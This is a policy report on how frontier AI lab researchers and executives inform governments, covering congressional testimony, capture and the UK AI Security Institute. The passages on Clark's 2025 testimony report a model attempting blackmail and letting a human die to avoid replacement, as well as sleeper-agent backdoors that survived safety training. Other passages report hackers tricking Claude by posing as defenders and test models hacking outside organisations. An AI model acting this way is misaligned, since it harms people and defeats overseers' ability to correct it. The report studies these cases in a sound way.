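# AI Company Safety Researchers as Expert Sources for Governments and International Assessments

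## Why governments needed the labs' researchers, and how their influence can be judged

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Since 2023, governments and international bodies have relied heavily on current and former employees of these companies, because few other people have seen how the newest models behave. Legislators have called them as witnesses, government testing institutes have hired them, and scientific panels have asked them to write, review or supply evidence. Supporters of regulation raised concerns about this influence early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for overseeing such models, warns that rules informed by private-sector expertise may end up favouring industry at society's expense.

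### What only the maker knows

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a model due for release next month could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Its officials cannot buy a copy and send it to a state laboratory, because until release the model is on its maker's computers. The company has probably already run the relevant tests. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its public release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and labs report results in a system card, a document they publish with the model.

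A lab chooses what to include in a model's system card. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science for policymakers, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. Some of the secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure, but it still leaves a government ministry without the evidence it needs. The ministry also could not build a comparable model and run its own experiments. The same report estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

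The gap is widest for models that the public never sees. Labs use their strongest systems internally, often for AI research, and sometimes in "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that regulators can learn about a product on the market from user complaints, outside researchers' tests and press coverage. An internal system produces none of these, so regulators learn of it when the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must hand over trial protocols and results before and during testing.

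*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) distinguishes between two things officials lack, technical skill and knowledge of how firms use AI in practice. On technical skill, it cites the US Government Accountability Office, which found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and blamed uncompetitive pay. Knowledge of practice includes how firms adjust a model once people are using it, or what they give up when they choose one safeguard over another. Better salaries would help with the skills shortage but would do less to supply knowledge of practice, because a specialist who leaves a lab for the civil service no longer sees what the lab is doing, and knowledge in this field quickly becomes outdated.

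Governments can and do ask developers for access to their models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists handing models over for pre-release testing among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility. *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026) describes American officials pressing Meta in June 2026 to submit its models for review. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. One government's access may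 also depend on another government. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

Governments lack some answers because the labs lack them too, not just because the labs withhold them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current tests do not reliably find dangerous abilities before release, that models sometimes do worse in tests than elsewhere, and that researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output. A lab researcher (someone a frontier lab employs at the time in question) has better access to the evidence than anyone else, but that evidence can be poor, and a minister who hears it from the person who ran the test may not realise how poor.

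### Four routes into government

Lab knowledge reaches the state in four main ways, and they differ in who gets to choose what passes along them.

Testimony and briefings are the quickest ways for governments to consult the labs' researchers. Lab employees answer legislators' questions in public or in private, and they decide what to emphasise. A legislator without technical staff can do little to check the answers, though rivals and critics can respond after a public hearing.

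When a lab researcher takes a government job, the government gains expertise that briefings cannot provide. She can tell whether a test result is meaningful and knows which awkward follow-up questions to ask. She also brings her former employer's habits of thought and may hope to return there. Officials move to industry too. Dickinson describes technology firms hiring former officials to lead their compliance divisions while California was writing its privacy regulations.

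Access for testing lets officials examine models themselves. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart exist largely for this purpose, and some labs also admit third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside both lab and government that test models or investigate incidents. The company still decides which version the testers get, for how long, with which safeguards switched off and with how much of the internal record. Government testers can also lose independence from the rest of government. Officials at the American centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

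The remaining way lab researchers influence governments is through documents. Lab employees write chapters of scientific assessments or review other people's drafts, and outside writers cite lab publications as evidence in reports that no lab employee worked on. Public comments on proposed rules, the subject of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), give regulators more evidence. This kind of influence is probably the hardest to see from outside, since readers of a finished report may be unable to tell which sentences a reviewer changed.

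### Who counts as "the labs"

Lab researchers, lab executives, lab alumni and people who depend on grants from the same donors have different things to offer and different reasons they might be wrong. Critics of these arrangements often treat industry as if it held a single view, and all four groups get called industry.

Lab researchers know the tests at first hand, but they draw a salary from the company, quite possibly own shares in it, and may have signed agreements that keep them from discussing unreleased work. Executives and policy staff, unlike researchers, can make promises on the company's behalf, but their job is to advance its interests, and they may know the experiments only from researchers' summaries. A committee that hears testimony from a chief executive may therefore not have heard from anyone who ran an evaluation.

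Lab alumni are people who used to work at a frontier lab and now work elsewhere. Some still own shares in the company and have friends there, and some left because they thought it was reckless. It is therefore wrong to count them all as industry representatives or all as independent. Their independence depends partly on when they left and what they still own.

The loosest use of "industry" includes people at think tanks, universities or testing organisations who have never worked for a lab, but whose funding comes from philanthropic donors who also support lab alumni and others worried about catastrophic risks from AI. These people have no wages or stock at stake in a lab's success. Critics object instead to a shared outlook, and perhaps a reluctance to offend a funder. That objection may be fair, but it is different from a commercial conflict of interest and needs separate evidence.

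A declaration of interests, in which experts list jobs, shares, funding and other ties, will show a researcher's stock options but almost nothing about a shared way of thinking. Recusal, which means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict, works when one or two members have the conflict. If most of the qualified people had to stand aside, the committee would lose most of its expertise, which is a worse problem than bias.

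### Capture, dependence and framing

Three words recur in complaints about the labs' role, and a case can fit one without fitting the others.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence makes public policy serve the industry at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for it. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that others could rebut, show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately sought the shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm benefits from a rule is not enough to prove capture, because the benefit could result from luck, a mistake by officials or the side effects of a good rule.

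Dickinson's example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried through a law of their own to head it off, relying in part on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Technology companies worked on the bill's definitions and exceptions rather than trying to kill it, and both came out vague and favourable to them. The example is useful partly because it is not a clear case of capture. Dickinson grants that the law expanded users' rights and that nobody need have acted in bad faith. If this was capture at all, Carpenter and Moss would call it the weak kind, where industry pressure reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no rule. The test is also hard to apply, because it compares the law with what Californian voters would otherwise have approved,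 and the legislature forestalled that vote. Engstrom (2013) points out that claims of capture in general need some conception of the public interest and rest on a difficult counterfactual.

They also disagree about what should follow. Dickinson argues that the danger of capture is a reason to avoid special laws for new technologies and rely on general ones. Carpenter and Moss think that people who find capture are far too quick to call for deregulation. The agencies studied in their volume, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, were only partly under industry influence. Carpenter and Moss seem to be right on the narrow question of what a finding of capture justifies, because weak capture is a reason to repair a rule, and having no rule would require evidence of something much worse.

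Informational dependence means that a public body relies on evidence that only the companies it regulates can produce or release. For example, California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires companies to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. As Kwon and Casper read the law, however, the state does not receive the underlying test data and cannot independently check the summaries. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice contain similar duties, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that it remains unclear which specific facts such reports should contain. This dependence does not imply that anyone has misled the state. Medicines regulators also depend on company trials, but the law differs in what it requires companies to reveal and when.

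Framing is a choice of which risks matter, what to call them, how to measure them and which remedies count as serious. The labs' frontier safety frameworks are written policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical capabilities, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the frameworks as a group put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. A legislature that treated these documents as the definition of AI safety would leave both out without having voted to do so. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar complaint that addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising, get too little attention, and it connects current priorities with corporate-led initiatives and technical publications. Even if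 the omission is real, the labs' ordering may be defensible, because a pandemic could kill a great many people and other laws may deal with abusive images.

The Carpenter and Moss test for capture requires intent, but framing can occur without it. An official who learned the subject at a lab may bring the lab's categories into government in good faith. By that test this is not capture, though its effect on policy could be the same. It therefore makes sense to ask not only whether a body has been captured, but more broadly whether the labs' view got more weight than its merits and the available alternatives would justify.

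### Four signs of outsized weight

There is no agreed method for judging the researchers' influence. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter complained that society has never settled on the measurements or red flags that would identify capture. Political scientists who study lobbying have at least identified the flaws in the obvious methods. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three of these methods. Researchers can trace a decision step by step, which tends to understate influence because private lobbying leaves gaps in the record. They can ask participants who was influential, which measures reputation. Or they can compare the outcome with what each group wanted, which tends to overstate influence because a group may get what it wanted for unrelated reasons. Dür recommends combining methods so that their errors partly offset one another.

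In the same spirit, an outsider can look for four signs in each case where a public body drew on the labs:

1. Seats: how many of the body's members, authors, staff or witnesses are current lab researchers, executives or alumni, and what they get to decide.
2. Evidence: whose studies and test results the body cites, and whether anybody outside the labs could have produced them.
3. Terms and thresholds: whether the body's vocabulary, list of risks and trigger points for action come from the labs' own documents.
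4. Outcomes: whether the decision followed the labs' wishes on points where others objected.

The last few words matter. If everyone in the room wanted the same clause, its adoption reveals nothing about who had influence.

Each sign of influence can mislead. Seats on a panel give lab employees an opportunity for influence, which people readily mistake for influence itself. Carpenter and Moss describe how Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president in 1892 advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, because the commission would come to share the railways' view. Generations of scholars quoted the letter as evidence of capture, although it contains only a prediction by one man with an interest in the outcome. A panel full of lab employees deserves similar scrutiny before anyone treats it as evidence of influence. The absence of lab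 employees doesn't rule out influence either, since a panel without them may work entirely from lab data.

Heavy citation of company research is ambiguous evidence of influence. It may only mean that nobody else could run the experiment, and an author may cite a lab's paper to criticise it. Borrowed vocabulary is ambiguous too, because officials in a hurry may adopt whatever worked-out scheme is available, and there are several. Anthropic grades its models by numbered "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical", and Meta has its own three-step scale.

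Those differences are substantive. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend), while OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities includes neither. So there may be no single thing that "the labs wanted". A rule that copies one company's practice can disadvantage its competitors, who then object to it, and anyone counting industry victories would have to decide which company had won.

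Policy outcomes are also hard to use as evidence of a lab's influence. A lab that loses may still have prevented something it would have liked even less. Officials may also give a lab what it wants without being lobbied, because they guessed what it would accept. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) starts from how little anyone knows about groups that reach their goals without actively lobbying. Stated positions are an unreliable guide to what companies want, because companies have reasons to ask for more than they want, or to publicly welcome a rule that they hope to soften in committee.

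All four signs can also appear because the experts were right. For example, lab researchers might tell a testing institute that their next model will be far better at finding flaws in software. The institute might then hire two of them, cite their results, adopt their severity scale and recommend the precautions they favour over a trade association's objections. If the model turns out as described, the institute has done its job. Agreement from people without ties to the lab, working from evidence the lab had not selected, would distinguish this from undue deference.

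When a body depends heavily on the labs for information, nobody can make that comparison, so neither critics nor the labs can show whether the advice was slanted or sound. Kwon and Casper describe a related circular problem, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could force companies to disclose. Outsiders can therefore usually learn more about the labs' influence from how a body sought independent evidence than from how many of the labs' employees were members. The body might have run its own tests, paid outside evaluators or demanded the raw results.

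## Testimony and briefings to the US Congress

Most lab employees who have testified to Congress about advanced AI have been executives or policy staff, and very few have been safety researchers. The table groups the witnesses at eight hearings by where they worked at the time. Lab employees account for eight appearances, including two by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Only Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that checks its models for dangerous abilities, worked mainly on testing. Dario Amodei did well-known research before he co-founded Anthropic, but he testified as its chief executive.

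| Hearing | Lab | Industry body or other company | Academia | Lab alumni | Civil society and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Sam Altman, OpenAI (executive) | Christina Montgomery, IBM | Gary Marcus, New York University | – | – |
| 25 July 2023, same subcommittee | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (executive) | – | Yoshua Bengio, Montreal; Stuart Russell, Berkeley | – | – |
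| 17 September 2024, same subcommittee | – | – | – | William Saunders (OpenAI); Margaret Mitchell (Google); David Evan Harris (Meta); Helen Toner (OpenAI's board) | – |
| 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman, OpenAI (executive) | Brad Smith, Microsoft; Lisa Su, AMD; Michael Intrator, CoreWeave | – | – | – |
| 25 June 2025, House China committee | Jack Clark, Anthropic (policy) | – | – | – | Thomas Mahnken, defence think tank; Mark Beall, AI Policy Network |
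| 2 December 2025, Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee (Anthropic's witness only) | Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic (policy) | – | – | – | – |
| 17 December 2025, House Homeland Security subcommittees | Logan Graham, Anthropic (research); Royal Hansen, Google (executive) | Eddy Zervigon, Quantum XChange; Michael Coates, Seven Hill Ventures | – | – | – |
| 4 June 2026, House Homeland Security subcommittee | Sandra Joyce, Google (executive) | Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum; Jack Cable, Corridor Security | – | – | Matthew Guariglia, Electronic Frontier Foundation |

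### Asking for regulation in 2023

Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license models above a capability threshold, set safety standards and require independent audits. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Marcus wanted a safety review before release, like the one for medicines. Critics suspected that Altman wanted licences because they would burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI. His statement that the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects weakens that suspicion but doesn't rule it out.

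In July the same subcommittee heard Amodei alongside two academics, Bengio and Russell, so its record allows a direct comparison between a lab's requests and those of people no lab employed. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described bias, privacy and misinformation as present risks and AI that escapes human control as a more distant one. He asked the senators to concentrate on a risk between the two, that within two to three years AI could help people cause mass destruction, above all with biology.

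Amodei's main evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that isn't available on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic found that AI models could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that, at the current pace, models might fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years. He described the findings only in broad terms and offered any interested senator a private briefing. There are good reasons not to publish such results, but the subcommittee had to take the finding largely on trust.

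Amodei's claim had a little outside evidence. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cited an exercise with students at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. Russell didn't compare this with what the students could have found using a search engine, so the exercise is weak evidence of how much the chatbots added. Later results, which come from Anthropic itself, suggest that Amodei was right at least about the direction. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, Anthropic's February 2025 model scored about 50 out of 100, and a successor released in May scored over 80.

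Amodei urged the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on the labs' servers. He said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government experts. He also asked Congress to fund the science of testing, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, overseeing the work. He accepted that such tests might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

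Bengio and Russell agreed with Amodei about the urgency, independent testing and public money for safety research. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, they went further than him mainly on remedies that could cost companies a lot. Bengio wanted licences, legal liability and at least as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also thought governments should stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to adapt, and that organisations working on defences against rogue AI should be non-profit. Russell wanted regulators to pull a system off the market if it broke the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon. A company might go out of business before it could show that the fault would never recur, which Russell saw as an advantage because it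 would give companies a strong reason to understand their systems.

Amodei and Russell also saw China differently. Amodei listed keeping the American lead among his reasons for securing the supply chain. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month earlier, thought people had slightly overstated the threat from them.

Two prominent academics shared the labs' fear of catastrophe and wanted tougher rules, which counts against the theory that the labs invented that fear to suit themselves. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the subcommittee had chosen academics who agreed with Amodei about the danger. All three witnesses had already signed the same public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. No witness argued that the long-term risks were exaggerated, or that Congress should deal with discrimination first.

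Amodei's written statement attributed AI progress to the number of chips, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, had read the statements in advance and gave the same three causes in his opening remarks, before Amodei spoke. Blumenthal's list of remedies relied less on Anthropic and included licensing, which Altman had requested and Amodei had not, and limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare.

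The senators were also aware of the company's interests. Josh Hawley spent his first round of questions on who owned Anthropic. Amodei could not remember the size of Google's stake, guessed that it was in the low double digits, and agreed that press reports of $300 million for at least 10 per cent sounded broadly correct. Blumenthal warned that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. He proposed letting citizens sue AI companies directly, so that enforcement would not depend on an agency alone.

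Between September and December that year, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues moved much of the discussion to nine closed-door "Insight Forums". The first brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology chiefs with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Elizabeth Warren complained that senators could not question them. The December forum on catastrophic risk included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, who both held technical roles, as well as Bengio, Russell and the sceptic Andrew Ng. Its participants held a wider range of views than the July panel, but the public could read only their prepared statements. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a policy roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research and left most regulation to the committees. It did not propose the licensing agency that Altman had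 asked for.

### Former insiders and a change of tone

In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from people who had left the labs. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff; Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google; Harris, who by then advised a Californian technology and democracy group; and Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board but had never been on its staff. Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, as she had throughout her time on the board.

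Saunders told the senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. An executive would have had little reason to volunteer that. Saunders and Toner both asked for legal protection for employees who report dangers, and Toner also wanted disclosure requirements and a proper system of outside audits. Former insiders are especially useful witnesses to how a company behaves, because its habits change more slowly than its models. Their knowledge of the models goes out of date quickly, and Saunders had left OpenAI that February, while Mitchell had left Google in 2021.

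By May 2025 the labs' requests had changed. Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. He now wanted a light federal framework and faster construction of data centres and power supplies. The other witnesses included no academics or critics, and came from Microsoft, a chipmaker and a company that rents out computing power, all of which stood to gain from that construction.

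Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have asked for licences in 2023 because he thought Congress was unlikely to impose them. Politics had also changed by 2025, with a new administration and much more anxiety about Chinese competition. A committee that had relied on his support for licensing would no longer have had it.

### How two experiments reached Neal Dunn

In June 2025, members of the House Select Committee on China used Anthropic's experiments to question Clark, a co-founder of the company. Clark is its head of policy and did not come as a researcher. The committee's *MEDIA ADVISORY* (2025) announced Clark, Mahnken and Beall as the three witnesses.

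*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes one experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the change was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to preserve itself through blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair. Models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world.

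In the other experiment, from 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then to do something harmful, such as writing code with security holes. They found that the hidden behaviour of these "sleeper agents" could survive standard safety training.

Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test in the newsletter of Clark, the witness he was questioning. In the transcript from the House Select Committee on China (2025), Dunn hesitated over whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, but he was careful to say that this was an experiment. He asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data.

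Clark said he shouldn't, because AI companies do this research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American testing centre was then called. Clark also argued that Americans would hear about such behaviour in American models but not in Chinese ones.

This was a poor answer to Dunn's question, because publishing a result warns people that a model may attempt blackmail but doesn't prevent it. In his written statement, Clark claimed that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. Yet the behaviour had appeared in models from every major lab, and he described no method for removing it.

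Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark cited the sleeper-agent research and estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a model for such behaviour. He concluded that the spread of Chinese models was a potential security threat. The experiment supports the claim that a developer could hide something that others would struggle to find. It provides no evidence that any Chinese company has done so, and an American company could do the same. In his written statement, Clark also concluded from the research that people need to be able to trust developers because some risks are hard to test for. A sceptic could use the same experiment to argue for better detection tools and deeper inspections, since it shows how hard it would be to tell whether developers deserved that trust.

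Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. The blogger Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, praised much of Clark's testimony but accused him of holding back how serious Anthropic thinks the situation is. Outsiders would find that hard to verify, and Clark was blunter later in the hearing. When Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that conduct AI research, Clark said that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor.

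Other members drew on Anthropic's work. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described a newer experiment in which a model let a human die to avoid being replaced. Clark first talked about edge cases, then confirmed the result when pressed. Krishnamoorthi also retold a story about Clark's diary that Clark had shared with members at an earlier meeting. Shontel Brown based a question about jobs on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude at work.

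Anthropic therefore had a good deal of influence over what the committee asked, partly because it publishes embarrassing results from its experiments, which gave members more to ask about. The other witnesses still broadened the discussion. When Ro Khanna asked about unemployment, Clark would recommend only that companies share more data, while Beall said that people might become unemployable.

Clark asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI across government. In an addendum, he also asked for quicker security approvals, direct purchasing from labs and, in effect, an AI assistant for every federal worker. These may be good ideas, but they would also help Anthropic sell its products.

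Khanna asked Clark whether the riskiest uses of AI should face some mandatory third-party checks, even if these only verified that a company had met its own standards. Clark thought it was too early and wanted government and industry to agree on the tests first, ideally within a year. Zvi thought Clark should simply have said yes. Amodei had also warned in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy, but he asked for a mandate anyway, along with funding to improve the tests.

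Anthropic disagreed with many technology companies about a moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then considering and those companies wanted. Clark preferred a federal framework but said that without one the country should keep the option of acting through the states. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. With a majority that large, Clark's testimony is unlikely to have changed the outcome.

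### Chips and cyber-espionage

At the June hearing, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its team had held influential roles in the Biden administration and at the donor organisation Open Philanthropy. Clark replied that the company wanted to win the race and make reliable technology. He did not describe any procedure for handling conflicts.

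Tarun Chhabra, who testified for Anthropic on 2 December, was an example of what Hinson meant, since he had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House. His *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025) nevertheless criticised that administration for acting too slowly. He mainly asked for strict export controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which he called the most significant factor within America's control. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies' output was probably around a hundred times as large. He urged the government not to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 or similar chips.

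Such controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in the policy it defends on security grounds. If this was an attempt at capture, it failed. By 17 December, Representative Shri Thanedar was protesting President Trump's agreement to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, which he blamed on the influence of Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic could supply much of the committees' information about AI and still lose to another company on the policy it cared about most.

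Thanedar was speaking at a hearing prompted by Anthropic's November report that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate much of an espionage campaign. According to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, the hackers targeted about 30 organisations and tricked Claude by presenting the work as defensive work for legitimate companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) told Anthropic in a letter that it wanted the company's testimony partly because of its central role in detecting and disrupting the activity.

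The committee had wanted chief executives, and wrote to Amodei, Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud and Zervigon, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Of the three, only Zervigon came. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows that Anthropic sent Graham and Google sent Hansen, its vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering.

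Graham was arguably better placed than Amodei to explain how the attack worked, because he led a team that studies what malicious users can do with models, but he was less able to make promises on the company's behalf. Members still heard about the incident mainly from Anthropic, whose product the hackers had used and which had detected the campaign, investigated it and written the report. In his disclosure form, Graham (2025) listed Anthropic's unpaid testing agreements with the American and British institutes and reported no relevant foreign payments. The House form mainly covers government and foreign money, and does not require witnesses to disclose whether they own shares in their employer.

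Members can ask witnesses further questions in writing after a hearing, but the process is slow. Seth Moulton ran out of time in June while asking about international norms for military AI, and Clark's written reply is dated 10 September, eleven weeks later (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

### Classified briefings and the Frontier Model Forum

In spring 2026 the labs began to show Congress material they would not discuss in public. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the two companies gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff in April. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees and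 the White House in the same week. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said such meetings helped ensure Congress was "asking the right questions".

Secrecy makes sense for details that could help an attacker, but it also keeps out the outside experts and competitors who could challenge the labs' account, and it prevents the public from comparing what a company says in private with what it says at a hearing. CyberScoop reported on another closed House briefing, which Graham and a policy colleague led for Anthropic. One attendee said that members of both parties were focused on keeping America's advantage in computing power. Chhabra had publicly recommended the same priority, though many members had already held it for years.

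The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee returned to the subject in public on 4 June. One of its witnesses, Chris Meserole, runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the forum the day after the July 2023 Senate hearing, according to *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023). Amazon and Meta have since joined. It is legally a business association but has a policy against lobbying. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole said the forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations and set up a private channel for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

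Meserole mainly argued that the new models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025 researchers had forecast that the best score on a hard software-engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in a year. Leading models reached about 80 per cent in early 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93 per cent for Mythos. Meserole drew on academic work, Mozilla and the British AI Security Institute as well as company documents, so his case for a steady trend did not depend on the labs alone.

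He promised not to advocate specific policy measures, but he did express preferences. He wanted clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law, and on when the public could see sensitive information that they give the government voluntarily. He also thought that strengthening the existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. This did not directly reverse what Altman had asked for in 2023, because the subject was information-sharing rather than whether to create a regulator. But by the speaker's own account, policymakers' awareness was still relatively low, even though the Forum had existed for nearly three years and several labs had their own agreements with the government, which could be as much a reason to doubt the existing channels as to build on them.

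Sandra Joyce, who ran Google's threat intelligence group, testified about attacks by foreign states and asked for grants to help local services defend themselves. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, complained that no leading American model was openly available to adapt, and said companies used Chinese ones for this reason. The fourth witness, Matthew Guariglia, came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. *ICYMI* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's official summary of the hearing, quotes answers from the other three witnesses but none from him. It is a press release built around two Republican members' questions, so it is a better guide to what the majority wanted to publicise than to everything members heard.

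### Other sources of advice, and the demand for chief executives

Congress sometimes holds hearings on AI without witnesses from the labs. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* records a China committee session on the theft of American AI at which all three witnesses came from think tanks. Congress can also call on academics. Bengio told senators in 2023 that many academic researchers have no commercial ties and have a reputation to protect, which makes them a good but imperfect yardstick. But academics need access to the systems they study. At the same hearing, Russell said he had spent three years negotiating a research agreement with a large social media platform, but the company withdrew at the end. An OECD official told him that about nine other people had reported the same experience.

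Congress's own support agencies have a similar problem. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed scientists to advise members. The Congressional Research Service still writes background papers, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) carries out technical assessments. In 2025 the GAO reported that companies were generally not disclosing how much energy and water their generative AI used, though both are much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people. Hiring more analysts would not by itself give Congress access to the results that the labs keep private.

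In August 2026, 19 House Democrats urged the Speaker to schedule open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath and independent experts would also speak (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that models under test had hacked outside organisations. The signers wanted to know what had gone wrong, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also raised the threat to jobs, which some of the chief executives had predicted.

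Amodei, Bengio and Russell had already testified under oath in 2023, and so had the witnesses in June 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* records. The demand was mainly for particular people to answer questions in public. A researcher could explain how a model got out of its test environment, but questions about negligence concern decisions on staffing, deadlines and acceptable risk, and a committee needs to hear from the people who made those decisions. Delia Ramirez, one of the two lead signers, had attended the December hearing to which Anthropic sent Graham instead of Amodei. Because her party was in the minority, it had to ask the Republican Speaker to arrange the hearings.

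## The UK Taskforce and AI Security Institute

While Congress mostly questioned people who still worked for the labs, the British government hired its own experts, some of them lab alumni, and asked the companies to let these experts test models. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of a new AI taskforce in June 2023, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had put his PhD on hold to join. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

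### From adopting AI to testing it

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the Institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was improving faster than even they had expected, and that it would greatly affect employment, security and the way governments work.

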